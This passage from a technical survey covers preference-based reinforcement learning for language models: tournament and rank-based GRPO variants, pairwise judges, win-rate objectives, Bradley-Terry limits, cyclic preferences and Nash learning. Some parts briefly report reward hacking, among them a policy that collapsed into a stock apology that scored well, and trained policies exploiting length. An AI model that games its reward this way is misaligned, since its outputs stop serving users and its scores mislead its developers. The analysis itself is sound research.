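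A policy always wins half its matches against itself, so the average win rate within a group stays at 50% even if the answers improve. A developer can't tell from the training reward whether the policy is getting better. *Tournament-GRPO* uses its reward curve only to check that nothing has broken, and measures progress on an outside benchmark.

Yu shows that this moving target does no lasting harm when every response has a fixed reward. Training stops changing the policy only when all the responses it still produces have equal rewards, and this equilibrium is stable only if that reward is the highest available. Otherwise, a better response that gains even a small probability beats nearly everything the policy produces, so its probability grows. The proof covers a finite list of options, each with its own parameter. This is much simpler than a language model, where changing the probability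 of one response changes many others.

Progress towards the best response isn't always steady. In a random search over 200,000 combinations of rewards and policies, Yu found that the total probability of the best options initially fell in 3.2% of cases. In one case, a mediocre option had 68% of the probability and the two best options had under 6% between them. The mediocre option beat the many poor ones, and because the policy produced it so often, its probability grew quickly enough to temporarily reduce that of the best two.

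Language models increasingly work as agents that take many steps, and a single verdict on the whole run says little about which steps were good. Yu's method starts *K* runs from the same state and, at chosen moments, compares what happened in each run from that moment on. The main theorem gives the expected update. It is the ordinary policy gradient, with the reward still to come at step *t* replaced by

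$$\big[1-(1-p_t)^{K-1}\big]\,u_t(G_t).$$

Here G_t is the reward still to come, u_t(G_t) is its win rate against the other runs still going at step *t*, and p_t is the share of runs that reach that step. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of the other runs gets that far. With eight runs, of which 10% reach step *t* on average, this term is about 0.52, so the step has roughly half the influence it would have without the term. In simulations, the formula matched the sampled updates to within about two standard errors, while leaving out the bracketed term produced errors of at least 14 standard errors.

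When two runs are compared at the same step, one may already be in a better position and will probably win whatever it does next. Yu therefore trains a second network on the same verdicts to predict the winner from the two positions alone, and subtracts its prediction from the verdict. This network uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but a poor fit only leaves more noise in the update and can't bias it, because the prediction doesn't depend on the action being judged.

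To measure how much discarding reward sizes hurts performance, Yu trained small networks on simulated control tasks and generated wins and losses from known rewards. On four tasks, the comparison method did not differ significantly from GRPO trained on the rewards themselves. But the results were consistent enough to show equivalence within a 10% margin on only one task, landing a spacecraft. On HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot learns to run, PPO with known rewards scored 4,488 and the comparison method scored 1,481. GRPO with known rewards scored only 1,622, so most of PPO's lead probably comes from its value function rather than from seeing reward sizes. Adding a value network to the comparison method raised its score to 2,196.

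### Winning often and earning more

These guarantees assume that a response always gets the same reward. When rewards vary, the option that wins most often can have the lower average reward. In Yu's example, one option always gets a reward of 0, while the other gets 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second option wins 90% of the time, but its mean reward is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1.

The gamble beats the sure 0 in 90% of draws and loses in 10%, which gives it a win-rate advantage of 0.8. Against another draw of the same gamble, its expected advantage is 0. The gamble therefore has a positive expected advantage as long as the policy sometimes chooses the sure option, and training continues until the policy always gambles. Maximising the average reward would instead have led the policy to choose the sure 0.

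Yu tested a version with five options, one of which won 90% of its comparisons but had a lower mean reward than the best option. In 20 runs, comparison training never settled on the option with the highest mean. Ordinary GRPO didn't either, although it was trained on the actual rewards. A version of GRPO that subtracted the group's mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation settled on that option in all 20 runs.

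GRPO fails here because dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the effect of one large loss. In a group of eight, no advantage can be lower than about −2.65, however large the loss. In the two-option example, 66% of groups with four draws of each option contain no losing gamble, so every gamble gets an advantage of +1 and every sure option gets −1. If one gamble loses, its reward of −20 becomes an advantage of −2.64, while the other three gambles get 0.46 each and the sure options get 0.31 each. The frequent small gains outweigh the rare loss, so on average GRPO makes the gamble more likely.

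A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same verdicts wouldn't help. The gamble wins nine times in ten, so the model would score it log 9, or about 2.2 points, above the sure option. The verdicts don't record that the gamble's losses are twenty times as large as its gains. A developer who worries about rare, serious failures needs another signal, such as ratings or a separate check for harm.

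The problem is smaller when the judge can see the risk. A judge who reads two pieces of medical advice can reject the one that is usually slightly better but occasionally dangerous. But a judge who sees only how one patient fared after each will usually choose the dangerous one.

### Ranks from a reward model

Developers can rank a group of responses by scoring each one separately with a reward model and sorting the scores, or by showing a judge two or more responses at a time and asking which is best. Scoring takes one score per response and always produces a consistent order. Comparison can take a verdict for every pair, which is 28 verdicts for a group of eight, and the verdicts may contradict one another.

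Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) use the first in *GOPO*. They argue that because reward models learn from comparisons, the order of their scores is more trustworthy than the gaps between them. In each group, the highest-scoring response gets an advantage of 2, the lowest gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced in between. For the group in the table above, the advantages would be −2, −2/3, 2/3 and 2. No judge compares responses during training.

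The experiments compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using groups of eight answers and the same two open reward models for both methods. On summarisation and chat, GPT-5 chose between the two policies' answers by majority vote over five criteria. GOPO won between 46% and 62% of comparisons, depending on the model, the task and the point in training, and between 49% and 59% at the final checkpoints. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

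That is a small but fairly consistent gain, and it may not all come from using ranks. For groups of eight, the average squared size of GOPO's advantages is 1.71, against 1 for GRPO. Both methods used the same learning rate, so GOPO took roughly 30% larger steps. Choi and colleagues derive this difference and connect it to GOPO's faster drift from the reference policy. Scaling GOPO's rank-based advantages down to the same average size as GRPO's would show how much of the gain remains.

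### Comparing every response with one anchor

A pairwise judge takes the least compute when it compares each response with one fixed answer. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from ByteDance, called Pairwise-RL. Its judge, a language model fine-tuned on 261,760 human comparisons, reads the new response and a stored anchor answer and outputs the probability that the new response is better. The system runs the judge on the pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities, so a response identical to the anchor gets exactly 0.5. PPO uses this average as its reward. Each response takes one comparison, or two passes through the judge, and PPO doesn't need a group of responses to the same prompt.

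The policy thus maximises its win rate against a fixed opponent, as in IPO. Confident verdicts count for more than hesitant ones, but the reward can't exceed 1. A response that already beats the opponent 98% of the time therefore has almost no reward left to gain. Xu and colleagues credit this ceiling with reducing reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The baseline was ordinary PPO with a reward model that scores each response separately. With a 70-billion-parameter policy, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on ByteDance's internal tests, and the baseline scored 50.9. Pairwise-RL did better on six of eight public benchmarks, with gains of 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, and 3.0 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It did worse by 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Besides the format of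 the judgement, the two systems differ in that Pairwise-RL's value function also takes the anchor answer as input. In a separate test on a smaller policy, removing the anchor from that input lowered scores on five of six skills.

The choice of anchor also affects the result. For each prompt, the developers sampled several answers from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning and used a reward model to pick one as the anchor. On the smaller policy, the final score rose from 39.2 with a single random answer to 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50, perhaps because picking from so many favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. Even the *worst* of five did better than a random answer, at 40.1. Xu and colleagues attribute this to consistency, since a random anchor is strong on one prompt and weak on the next, so the same win probability means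 different things on different prompts.

### Tournaments within a group

Comparing every response with a single anchor gives less information about how two good responses compare with each other. Comparing every pair provides that information, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests five tournament layouts to find a compromise between the two methods. Its policies are agents that use search tools to plan trips or write research reports. The judge, Alibaba's large model Qwen3-Max, reads two complete runs, including the reasoning and tool calls, and scores both. It scores each pair in both orders, and the run with the higher total wins.

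Training on wins and losses between runs is meant to fix a problem with scoring each run separately. As the policy improves, the judge's scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9, and the random variation in repeated scores of one run becomes as large as the differences between runs. GRPO then divides by this small spread, which turns the noise into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

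All five layouts used groups of eight and an 8-billion-parameter policy. The table shows win rates against stored answers from strong commercial models on a travel-planning test. The policy's win rate before reinforcement learning was 16.4%.

| Layout | How it works | Comparisons for eight runs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Every run meets the one that the policy produces without random sampling | 7 | 27.8% |
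| Swiss system | Runs with equal records meet over three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Two defeats eliminate a run; the draw is random | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Anchor comparisons set the seeds, then a knockout follows | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | Every run meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeding matters because a knockout ranks runs by how far they get. In a random draw of eight, the two best runs have a one-in-seven chance of meeting in the first round, and the loser is then ranked in the bottom four. Seeding by the anchor comparisons makes such an early meeting less likely. The seeded knockout came within half a point of the full round robin with half as many comparisons. With 16 runs, it needs 30 comparisons instead of 120.

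Zhang and colleagues then trained with the seeded layout, using groups of 16 for travel planning and writing and groups of eight for research reports. After each tournament, they converted the runs' ranks to evenly spaced rewards between 0 and 1 and applied GRPO's usual formula. The resulting ArenaRL policy had a 41.8% win rate on travel planning. Training with GRPO on separate scores from the same judge gave a win rate of 16.4%, no better than before training, and GSPO, a related algorithm, gave 17.2%. On a research-report test, the win rates were 64.3% for ArenaRL and 25.2% for each of the other two. ArenaRL's policy also finished 99% of the reports, compared with 17% for GRPO's. On three writing benchmarks, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6.

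The gaps are large, but ArenaRL both replaced scores with comparisons and showed its judge the whole run, while the baselines' judge saw only the final answer. That extra information could matter as much as the switch to comparisons, because an agent can use its tools badly or run out of space before finishing. Qwen3-Max was also one of the two judges in the agent evaluations, which favours a policy trained on its judgments. The AI evaluators agreed with people 73.9% of the time, so the improvement doesn't reflect only one model's preferences.

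*Tournament-GRPO* includes a better-controlled test. All methods use the same judge (Qwen2.5-72B), prompts and 7-billion-parameter policy. They differ only in how they turn the judge's verdicts into rewards. The policy writes eight research reports per prompt, and the judge compares pairs of reports in a randomly drawn knockout tournament, which takes seven calls. Each win earns a report one point. The tournament may be repeated with new draws, in which case the points are added together. The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench after 600 training steps. The untrained policy scored 32.1.

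| Source of the reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 or more | 11 hours | 39.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 89 hours | 46.3 |
| One knockout | 7 | 60 hours | 42.4 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 63 hours | 51.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 68 hours | 52.3 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73 hours | 46.3 |

Comparisons usually did better than separate scores here, but they took five to eight times as long. The ordering among the comparison methods is much less certain, because each figure comes from a single training run and the six-point drop with a fourth knockout is unexpected. By step 1,100, four knockouts had reached 55.0 and three had fallen to 47.8. GDPO, a scoring method that normalises each criterion's scores separately, had also caught up with the all-pairs method, at 50.7 against 50.6.

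A few knockouts could do better than comparing every pair, even though they use fewer verdicts. Part of the reason may be that knockout points aren't evenly spaced. With eight reports and a judge that never errs, the best report always collects 3 points, while the second-best averages 1.43, the fourth-best 0.69 and the worst 0. The gap between first and second is therefore more than half of the whole range, whereas win rates put equal gaps between neighbours. Repeating the knockout averages out the luck of the draw but keeps this spacing. A tournament can thus bring gaps of different sizes back into the update, with the tournament's layout setting them instead of a reward model.

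The judge used to train these policies also graded them. When Qwen3-30B, a judge not used in training, graded the policies from step 600, tournament training scored between 38.6 and 43.1, the all-pairs method 35.5 and the best scoring method 33.5. The differences were much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, where the best tournament setting scored 52.5, the all-pairs method 51.7 and the best scoring method 50.6.

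A policy can even judge its own responses. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write a group of answers, compare every pair several times in both orders, and train on the resulting win rates. To keep the model from favoring longer answers, they counted only pairs whose lengths differed by less than about 20%, and gave more credit when the shorter answer won. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. A method in which the model scored its own answers one at a time and then trained with DPO reached 51.3%, but it also differed from SERL by training on data collected in advance. SERL gives the model a further reward when its verdicts agree with its overall ranking of the group, which encourages consistent verdicts but doesn't ensure that they are correct.

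### Is win rate the right goal?

These methods all treat winning as the goal. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that preference data supports no other goal. They impose two conditions on any rule that grades a policy with a single number, given a set of prompts, a judge and an opponent.

The first covers the simplest case, with one prompt, one possible response and one opposing response. The grade must then rise whenever the response's chance of winning rises. The second says that the grade must respect how often things happen. If a policy behaves like policy A 70% of the time and like policy B 30% of the time, its grade must be 70% of A's plus 30% of B's, and the same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. Any real situation is a mixture of the simplest cases, so the two conditions leave only one form:

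$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\mu}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\,|\,x)\big)\Big],$$

where μ is the opponent and *h* is any strictly increasing function. If *h* leaves probabilities unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. The result excludes some common measures. The share of stored pairs that a policy ranks correctly, for instance, violates the second condition, because the policy might never write the responses in those pairs.

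The theorem is correct, but it shows less than its conclusion suggests because it leaves the choice of *h* open. If *h* is the log-odds, which is also an option for Ψ in the family of objectives that includes IPO, the ordinary RLHF objective passes the theorem's test too under Bradley-Terry. The choice of *h* can also change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy wins 60% of the time on every prompt, and another wins 99% on half the prompts and 15% on the rest. The first has the higher average win rate (60% against 57%), but the second has the higher average log-odds (1.43 against 0.41), and the data don't determine which policy is better.

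The opponent can also be chosen freely. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if Bradley-Terry holds, every choice of *h* and opponent leads to the same best policy. If it does not hold, different choices can lead to different policies. A KL penalty can have the same effect even when Bradley-Terry holds, as the comparison of DPO and IPO showed.

The second condition also rules out goals that a developer might reasonably have. A grade that averages over prompts and responses can't give extra weight to the worst prompt or reward a policy for varied answers. The only goal that the data supports may also differ from the one people want. In Yu's gamble, the win rate favours the option that loses money because the comparisons didn't record how much money was at stake.

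In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, methods that optimise a win rate directly, a group in which they include RLHF, did worse than the theory predicts because they are hard to optimise. How well the optimisation went predicted the final result better than the choice of objective did, so they recommend training with several random seeds. DPO is easier to run, but they prove that lowering its loss doesn't necessarily raise the win rate, so they advise saving several versions of the policy during training and keeping the one that wins most often.

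## What happens when preferences do not fit a single score?

Win-rate training gives different results against different opponents when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The simplest case is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A.

A developer can still fit the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons, but the result depends on which pairs the judges saw. If they compared all three pairs equally often, each response won half its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If they compared only A with B and B with C, the model fits both pairs perfectly. A 70% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.85, so A scores 1.69 above C, and the model predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the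 true rate is 30%. This error does not show up in the training loss, which covers only the pairs in the data.

Uneven sampling can also change the ranking. If judges compare C with A twice as often as the other pairs, the fit ranks C first, B second and A last, and predicts that A beats B only 46% of the time.

### When a single score can fit

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out exactly when scores exist and what the fit produces when they don't. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a dataset's win probabilities if and only if some positive function *h* satisfies

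$$\frac{P(y\succ y'\,|\,x)}{P(y'\succ y\,|\,x)}=\frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

for every pair in the data. The score is then the logarithm of *h*. It follows that the odds around any loop of responses must multiply to 1, because each *h* appears once on top and once underneath. In the 70% cycle they multiply to 12.7. The condition can also fail without a cycle, as in the earlier example with win rates of 73%, 73% and 75%, where the odds multiply to 2.4.

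Drawing the winner and the loser independently for each prompt guarantees that scores exist. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can arrange this, for instance by taking winners from a "good" generator and losers from a "bad" one. But then the Bradley-Terry model fits regardless of what people think of the answers, and the score measures which generator probably wrote the response, so a good fit on such data is not evidence that human preferences follow a score.

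When no scores fit, the Bradley-Terry loss equals

$$\mathrm{constant}+Z\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{true win probability}\,\|\,\text{predicted win probability})\big],$$

where *Z* is a fixed positive number. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, and a pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. In the cycle with equal sampling, every pair contributes a divergence of 0.08. With only two pairs compared, those two contribute nothing, while the divergence on the missing pair is 0.74 and has no weight.

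The policy usually generates the response pairs in the data, so the pairs change as the policy does. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a reward model therefore goes out of date between rounds of training even if the judges' preferences stay the same. A model that reads both responses and predicts the winner doesn't have this problem in principle, since the right prediction for a pair doesn't depend on how often the pair appears in the data. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on rare pairs.

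### How often do preferences form cycles?

Chance alone produces many apparent cycles. If judges really rank A above B and B above C, but each verdict has a 30% chance of being wrong, 21% of such triples will look cyclic with one verdict per pair. Low accuracy isn't evidence of cycles either. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that Bradley-Terry reward models reach only about 70% accuracy in practice and suggests that the Bradley-Terry assumption may be too simple for human preferences. But if responses typically differ by 0.85 points, even the true scores would predict only 70% of the verdicts.

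Disagreement between raters can produce a cycle even if every rater is consistent. In the Condorcet paradox, a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

If every rater has a consistent ranking, the three win rates in a cycle can average at most two-thirds. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the win rates across all raters add up to at most 2. Random mistakes can't push the total above 2 either. A 65% cycle can therefore come from consistent raters who disagree with each other, but the win rates in the 70% cycle add up to 2.1. If the same raters judged every pair in that cycle, some of them must have cyclic preferences of their own or change their criteria from one pair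 to the next.

Some published evidence concerns disagreement between criteria. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, found cycles on 57% of prompts in a test built from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses on five attributes. They trained one reward model per attribute and used the five models' scores as votes on every pair among 20 responses to each prompt. Each model gives every response a single score, so no model can produce a cycle alone. The cycles come from giving equal votes to helpfulness, correctness, coherence, brevity and simplicity. The models were only 59% to 78% accurate.

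Even so, a third of the prompts had between one and nine cycles. If every vote had been a coin flip, 20 different responses would have contained about 285 three-way cycles on average, so the combined preferences were much closer to a ranking than to chance.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the cyclic test sets in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* by switching criteria between pairs, so one response might beat another on honesty and lose to a third on helpfulness. They also give examples meant to show that cycles can arise under fixed criteria, but these depend on evaluators caring about different things. In the first example, the three answers' ratings add up to 17, 14 and 13, which ranks the answers without a cycle.

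Pásztor and colleagues cite earlier observations of cycles in both human feedback and language models' annotations. The 57% figure can't serve as an estimate of how often one person's or one AI judge's preferences form cycles, which is the rate that matters if a single judge supplies all the labels.

### Models that represent cycles

The simplest alternative to a reward model is a preference model that reads both responses together, as Pairwise-RL's judge does. Ye and colleagues train a language model to print "A" or "B" and use its probability of printing "A" as the probability that response A is preferred. This model can represent any set of preferences, including cycles. However, it has to run once per pair, so comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 runs, while a reward model can score them all in 100. Its output can also depend on the order of the responses, so developers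 shuffle the order in training.

Zhang and colleagues' general preference model needs only one run per response. Instead of a score, it gives each response a vector, which is a list of 2*k* numbers. In the smallest version, with two numbers per response, the log-odds of response *i* beating response *j* are

$$s(i\succ j)=v_{i1}v_{j2}-v_{i2}v_{j1}.$$

Swapping the responses changes only the sign of the result, so the two win probabilities add up to 1. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to the difference between the first numbers, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

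The formula gives the product of the two vectors' lengths times the sine of the angle from the first to the second, so it can represent the 70% cycle. If A, B and C are vectors of length 1, each 120 degrees further round than the last, the angles from A to B, B to C and C back to A are all 120 degrees. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, and log-odds of 0.87 correspond to a win rate of 70%.

Longer vectors add more such planes, and the full model also learns how much weight to give each plane for a given prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2*k* numbers can represent any preferences among *k* responses. In their experiments, the vectors have only two to eight numbers, while the number of possible responses is practically unlimited, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained model can represent every cycle.

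### Do the benchmark gains come from handling cycles?

On Zhang and colleagues' cyclic test sets, their model was right on every pair, while the Bradley-Terry model was right on 50% to 63%. A scalar model can be right on at most two of the three pairs in a three-way cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model scored close to the maximum possible on three of the four sets. The test pairs came from the training data, and training made 50 passes over sets of only 216 to 363 examples. The results therefore confirm that Zhang and colleagues' model can store cycles, but they provide little evidence about whether it can predict new ones.

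The RewardBench results are more informative. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a model that can represent cycles replaces a Bradley-Terry model trained from the same base model on the same data.

| Alternative model | Base model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | +12.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 | +5.6 |
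| Vectors, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | +5.0 | +1.8 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Both responses read together, Ye and colleagues | Gemma 2B | +1.0 | −0.3 | +1.6 | +6.5 |
| Both responses read together, Ye and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | −0.5 | +0.2 | +1.8 | +7.0 |

A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and RewardBench tests each pair separately, so a perfect scalar model could in principle get every pair right. Alternatives to scalar models may still benefit from fitting contradictory training data better, but the pattern of gains doesn't suggest this. Ye and colleagues' gains are mostly in reasoning (mathematics and code), where answers are usually right or wrong, so cycles should be rare. The gains more likely come from reading two solutions together, which lets a model find the line where they diverge.

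Zhang and colleagues' model reads each response separately and improves on the Bradley-Terry baseline mostly in chat. Its average gain fell from 7.4 points with the 2-billion-parameter base model to 1.3 with the larger one. The smaller baseline may also have been weak, since it scored 67% on chat, while Ye and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model, trained from the same base model on different data, scored 95%. The 1.3-point gain is the best of 16 configurations, three of which did worse than the Bradley-Terry model. Extra capacity and tuning could account for gains of this size. Training both kinds of model on data with the cycles removed would help show whether the gain comes from handling cycles, because such a gain should then disappear.

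Zhang and colleagues trained policies with vector preference models and with Bradley-Terry models. The policies trained with vector models had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. But they also wrote longer answers, and after adjustment for length they did worse in 10 of the 12. In the comparison with the largest difference in length, their answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model.

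### Nash learning: preferences as a game

A model that represents cycles doesn't settle what the policy should do about them. If C beats A, A beats B and B beats C, any response the policy settles on loses to another. Munos and colleagues propose treating the problem as a game in which two policies each answer the prompt and a preference model picks the winner. The goal is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

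$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that when both players use it, neither can gain by switching. The game is symmetric, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent.

To find the equilibrium for the 70% cycle, let the policy choose A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. An opponent that always answers A beats this policy with probability 0.5*a* + 0.7*b* + 0.3*c*, which equals 0.5 + 0.2(*b* − *c*) because the probabilities add up to 1. At equilibrium no opponent can win more than half its matches, so *b* must be at most *c*. The same calculation for B and C shows that *c* must be at most *a* and *a* at most *b*. All three must therefore be equal, so the equilibrium policy plays each response a third of the time. Every opponent then wins exactly half its matches, whereas a policy that always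 answered A would lose 70% of the time to one that always answered C.

Unequal cycles have less intuitive solutions. If A's win rate against B rises to 90% and the other two win rates stay at 70%, the equilibrium gives C half the probability and A and B a quarter each. C gains from A's improvement because C beats A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair would rank A first. If one response beats all the others, however, the equilibrium without a KL penalty always chooses it.

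Munos and colleagues argue that mixing responses respects a divided population's preferences better than choosing one response. In their example, three groups of raters of nearly equal size have preferences that together form a cycle. A tiny change in the groups' sizes moves the reward-maximising policy entirely from one response to another, while the equilibrium mix of responses changes only slightly. This difference is largest without the KL penalty that developers normally use. If one group is two percentage points smaller than a third of the population, the three Bradley-Terry scores differ by at most 0.04. With the penalty's weight β at 0.1 and a reference policy that treats the responses equally, standard RLHF would choose the three responses about 40%, 33% and 27% of the time.

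Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward, because each improvement changes the opponent. Training against the current policy can circle around the equilibrium instead of reaching it. In Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy, which makes training more stable. They prove that after *T* updates the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium of the KL-regularised game is at most 8/(τ²(*T* + 1)), where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With τ at 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates. The theorem assumes that the preference probabilities are known exactly and that the policy can set each response's probability separately.

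In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, the best Nash-MD policy won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF baseline, as judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large. A policy trained only against the current version of itself won 48.9%, and one trained against the fixed starting policy won 14.8%. The researchers say they didn't intend the experiment to show that either approach is better, since the two used different models of preference and the settings weren't tuned.

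Pásztor and colleagues' later comparison has a different problem. Nash-MD beat a standard reinforcement-learning method 61% of the time, but the standard method had collapsed into giving a stock apology for not discussing politics, which scored well for brevity and simplicity. Its loss looks more like a result of reward hacking than of a failure to represent cyclic preferences.

A policy that mixes answers may also give different answers to the same question, which is a practical drawback. Pásztor and colleagues suggest a game in which one player answers first and the other sees the answer and tries to beat it. A user who dislikes the first answer can then ask for the second player's. In a symmetric cycle, a user whose favourite is A sees it within two tries 56% of the time with sampling from the Nash equilibrium and 67% of the time with this method. Within three tries, the figures are 70%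 and 100%. In experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the second player's answers beat Nash-MD's 59% of the time, but the method has to generate two answers instead of one.

### What the generality costs in comparisons

If each response has a single score, comparing 99 well-chosen pairs can be enough to put 100 responses on one scale, because the score difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Without scores, a developer can't infer how A does against C from the other two results, and the result for each of the 4,950 pairs is a separate unknown. A network has to predict the pairs that weren't compared by generalising from similar ones.

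Ye and colleagues prove guarantees for this setting under strong assumptions. The developer chooses from a finite set of candidate preference functions that includes the true one, and can compute the equilibrium for any candidate. Their method for stored data is cautious. It keeps every candidate that fits the data reasonably well and picks the policy with the best worst case. With *n* comparisons, the policy's regularised win rate against its strongest opponent falls short of one half by at most

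$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathcal{C}\,\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability 1 − δ, where |𝒫| is the number of candidates. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many comparisons, which is normal for statistical estimates. The generality appears in the other two terms. The set of candidates has to be large enough to include arbitrary preferences between pairs, and the coverage coefficient 𝒞 is small only if the data reveal how the equilibrium policy does against every possible opponent.

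Ye and colleagues doubt that real data meet this condition. They cite an earlier RLHF run in which responses became, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as likely as under the starting policy. A stored dataset from the starting policy would contain almost no such responses.

Collecting new comparisons during training avoids that condition. Ye and colleagues' online method trains one policy to play the equilibrium and a second to find opponents whose results are still uncertain. It needs about 18*T*² log(2*T*|𝒫|/δ)/ε² comparisons to bring the shortfall below ε, where the number of rounds *T* depends on how hard the preference function is to learn. Nobody can compute the ideal second policy for a real language model, so they take the best of four sampled responses instead. The resulting policy won 78% of the time against one trained with IPO on stored data. But it also had fresh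 comparisons, so the result doesn't isolate the value of dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption.

Active exploration may be essential. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a simpler method, which samples only from its current policy, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β. At β = 0.01, the policy has a 90% chance of remaining far from the equilibrium after 1.8 billion samples, because it almost never produces the response that would expose its weakness. At β = 0.1, the bound is too weak to matter. The paper's own method adds exploration and removes the exponential growth. Online DPO has the same weakness even when Bradley-Terry holds, so the problem comes from poor exploration rather than from general preferences.

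More structure brings better guarantees. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, assume that each response has *d* known features φ and that

$$P(y\succ y')=\mu\big(\phi(y)^{\top}\Theta\,\phi(y')\big),$$

where μ is a known curve such as the logistic function and Θ is an unknown matrix whose entries change sign when rows and columns swap. This is close to Zhang and colleagues' vector model with the features fixed in advance. A linear reward model with 100 features has 100 weights to learn, while Θ has 4,950.

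Lee and colleagues measure regret, which adds up over *T* rounds how far each policy falls short of one half against its strongest opponent. With a regularisation penalty of strength 1/η, their simplest algorithm has a regret of at most order

$$\min\left\{\frac{\eta\,d^4(\log T)^2}{C_{\min}},\;\frac{d^2\sqrt{T}\,\log T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}}\right\},$$

leaving out constants. C_min measures how well the sampled responses cover all directions in feature space. The first bound hardly grows with *T*, so the average shortfall per round shrinks almost in proportion to 1/*T*. Previous proofs of such fast rates depended on the KL penalty, and Lee and colleagues extend them to any strongly convex penalty, a broad class of functions that curve upwards everywhere.

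Because C_min can't exceed 1/*d*, both bounds still require about 32 times as many rounds when the number of features *d* doubles, even with ideal coverage. A second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. It takes advantage of cases where Θ has a low rank, meaning that a few underlying dimensions explain the preferences. Its bound barely depends directly on *d*, but it depends even more strongly on C_min. Both algorithms assume that the developer can compute equilibria and has a policy that covers the feature space.

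### When a scalar fit is enough

Given these drawbacks, a developer might reasonably keep the scalar model and accept some error. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why this often works. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every alternative. The paper shows that if the data contain one verdict per pair, the reward model ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, even if preferences among the other responses form cycles. This happens because raising the score of a response that wins every comparison always lowers the loss.

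When each pair has several verdicts, a Bradley-Terry fit may not rank first the response that wins a majority against every other. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. With equal sampling, the fit ranks B first, because B's large lead over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing the verdicts on each pair with the majority's choice, which puts A first. This isn't clearly an improvement, since B nearly ties with A and beats C far more often than A does. Taking majorities also discards how strong each preference is.

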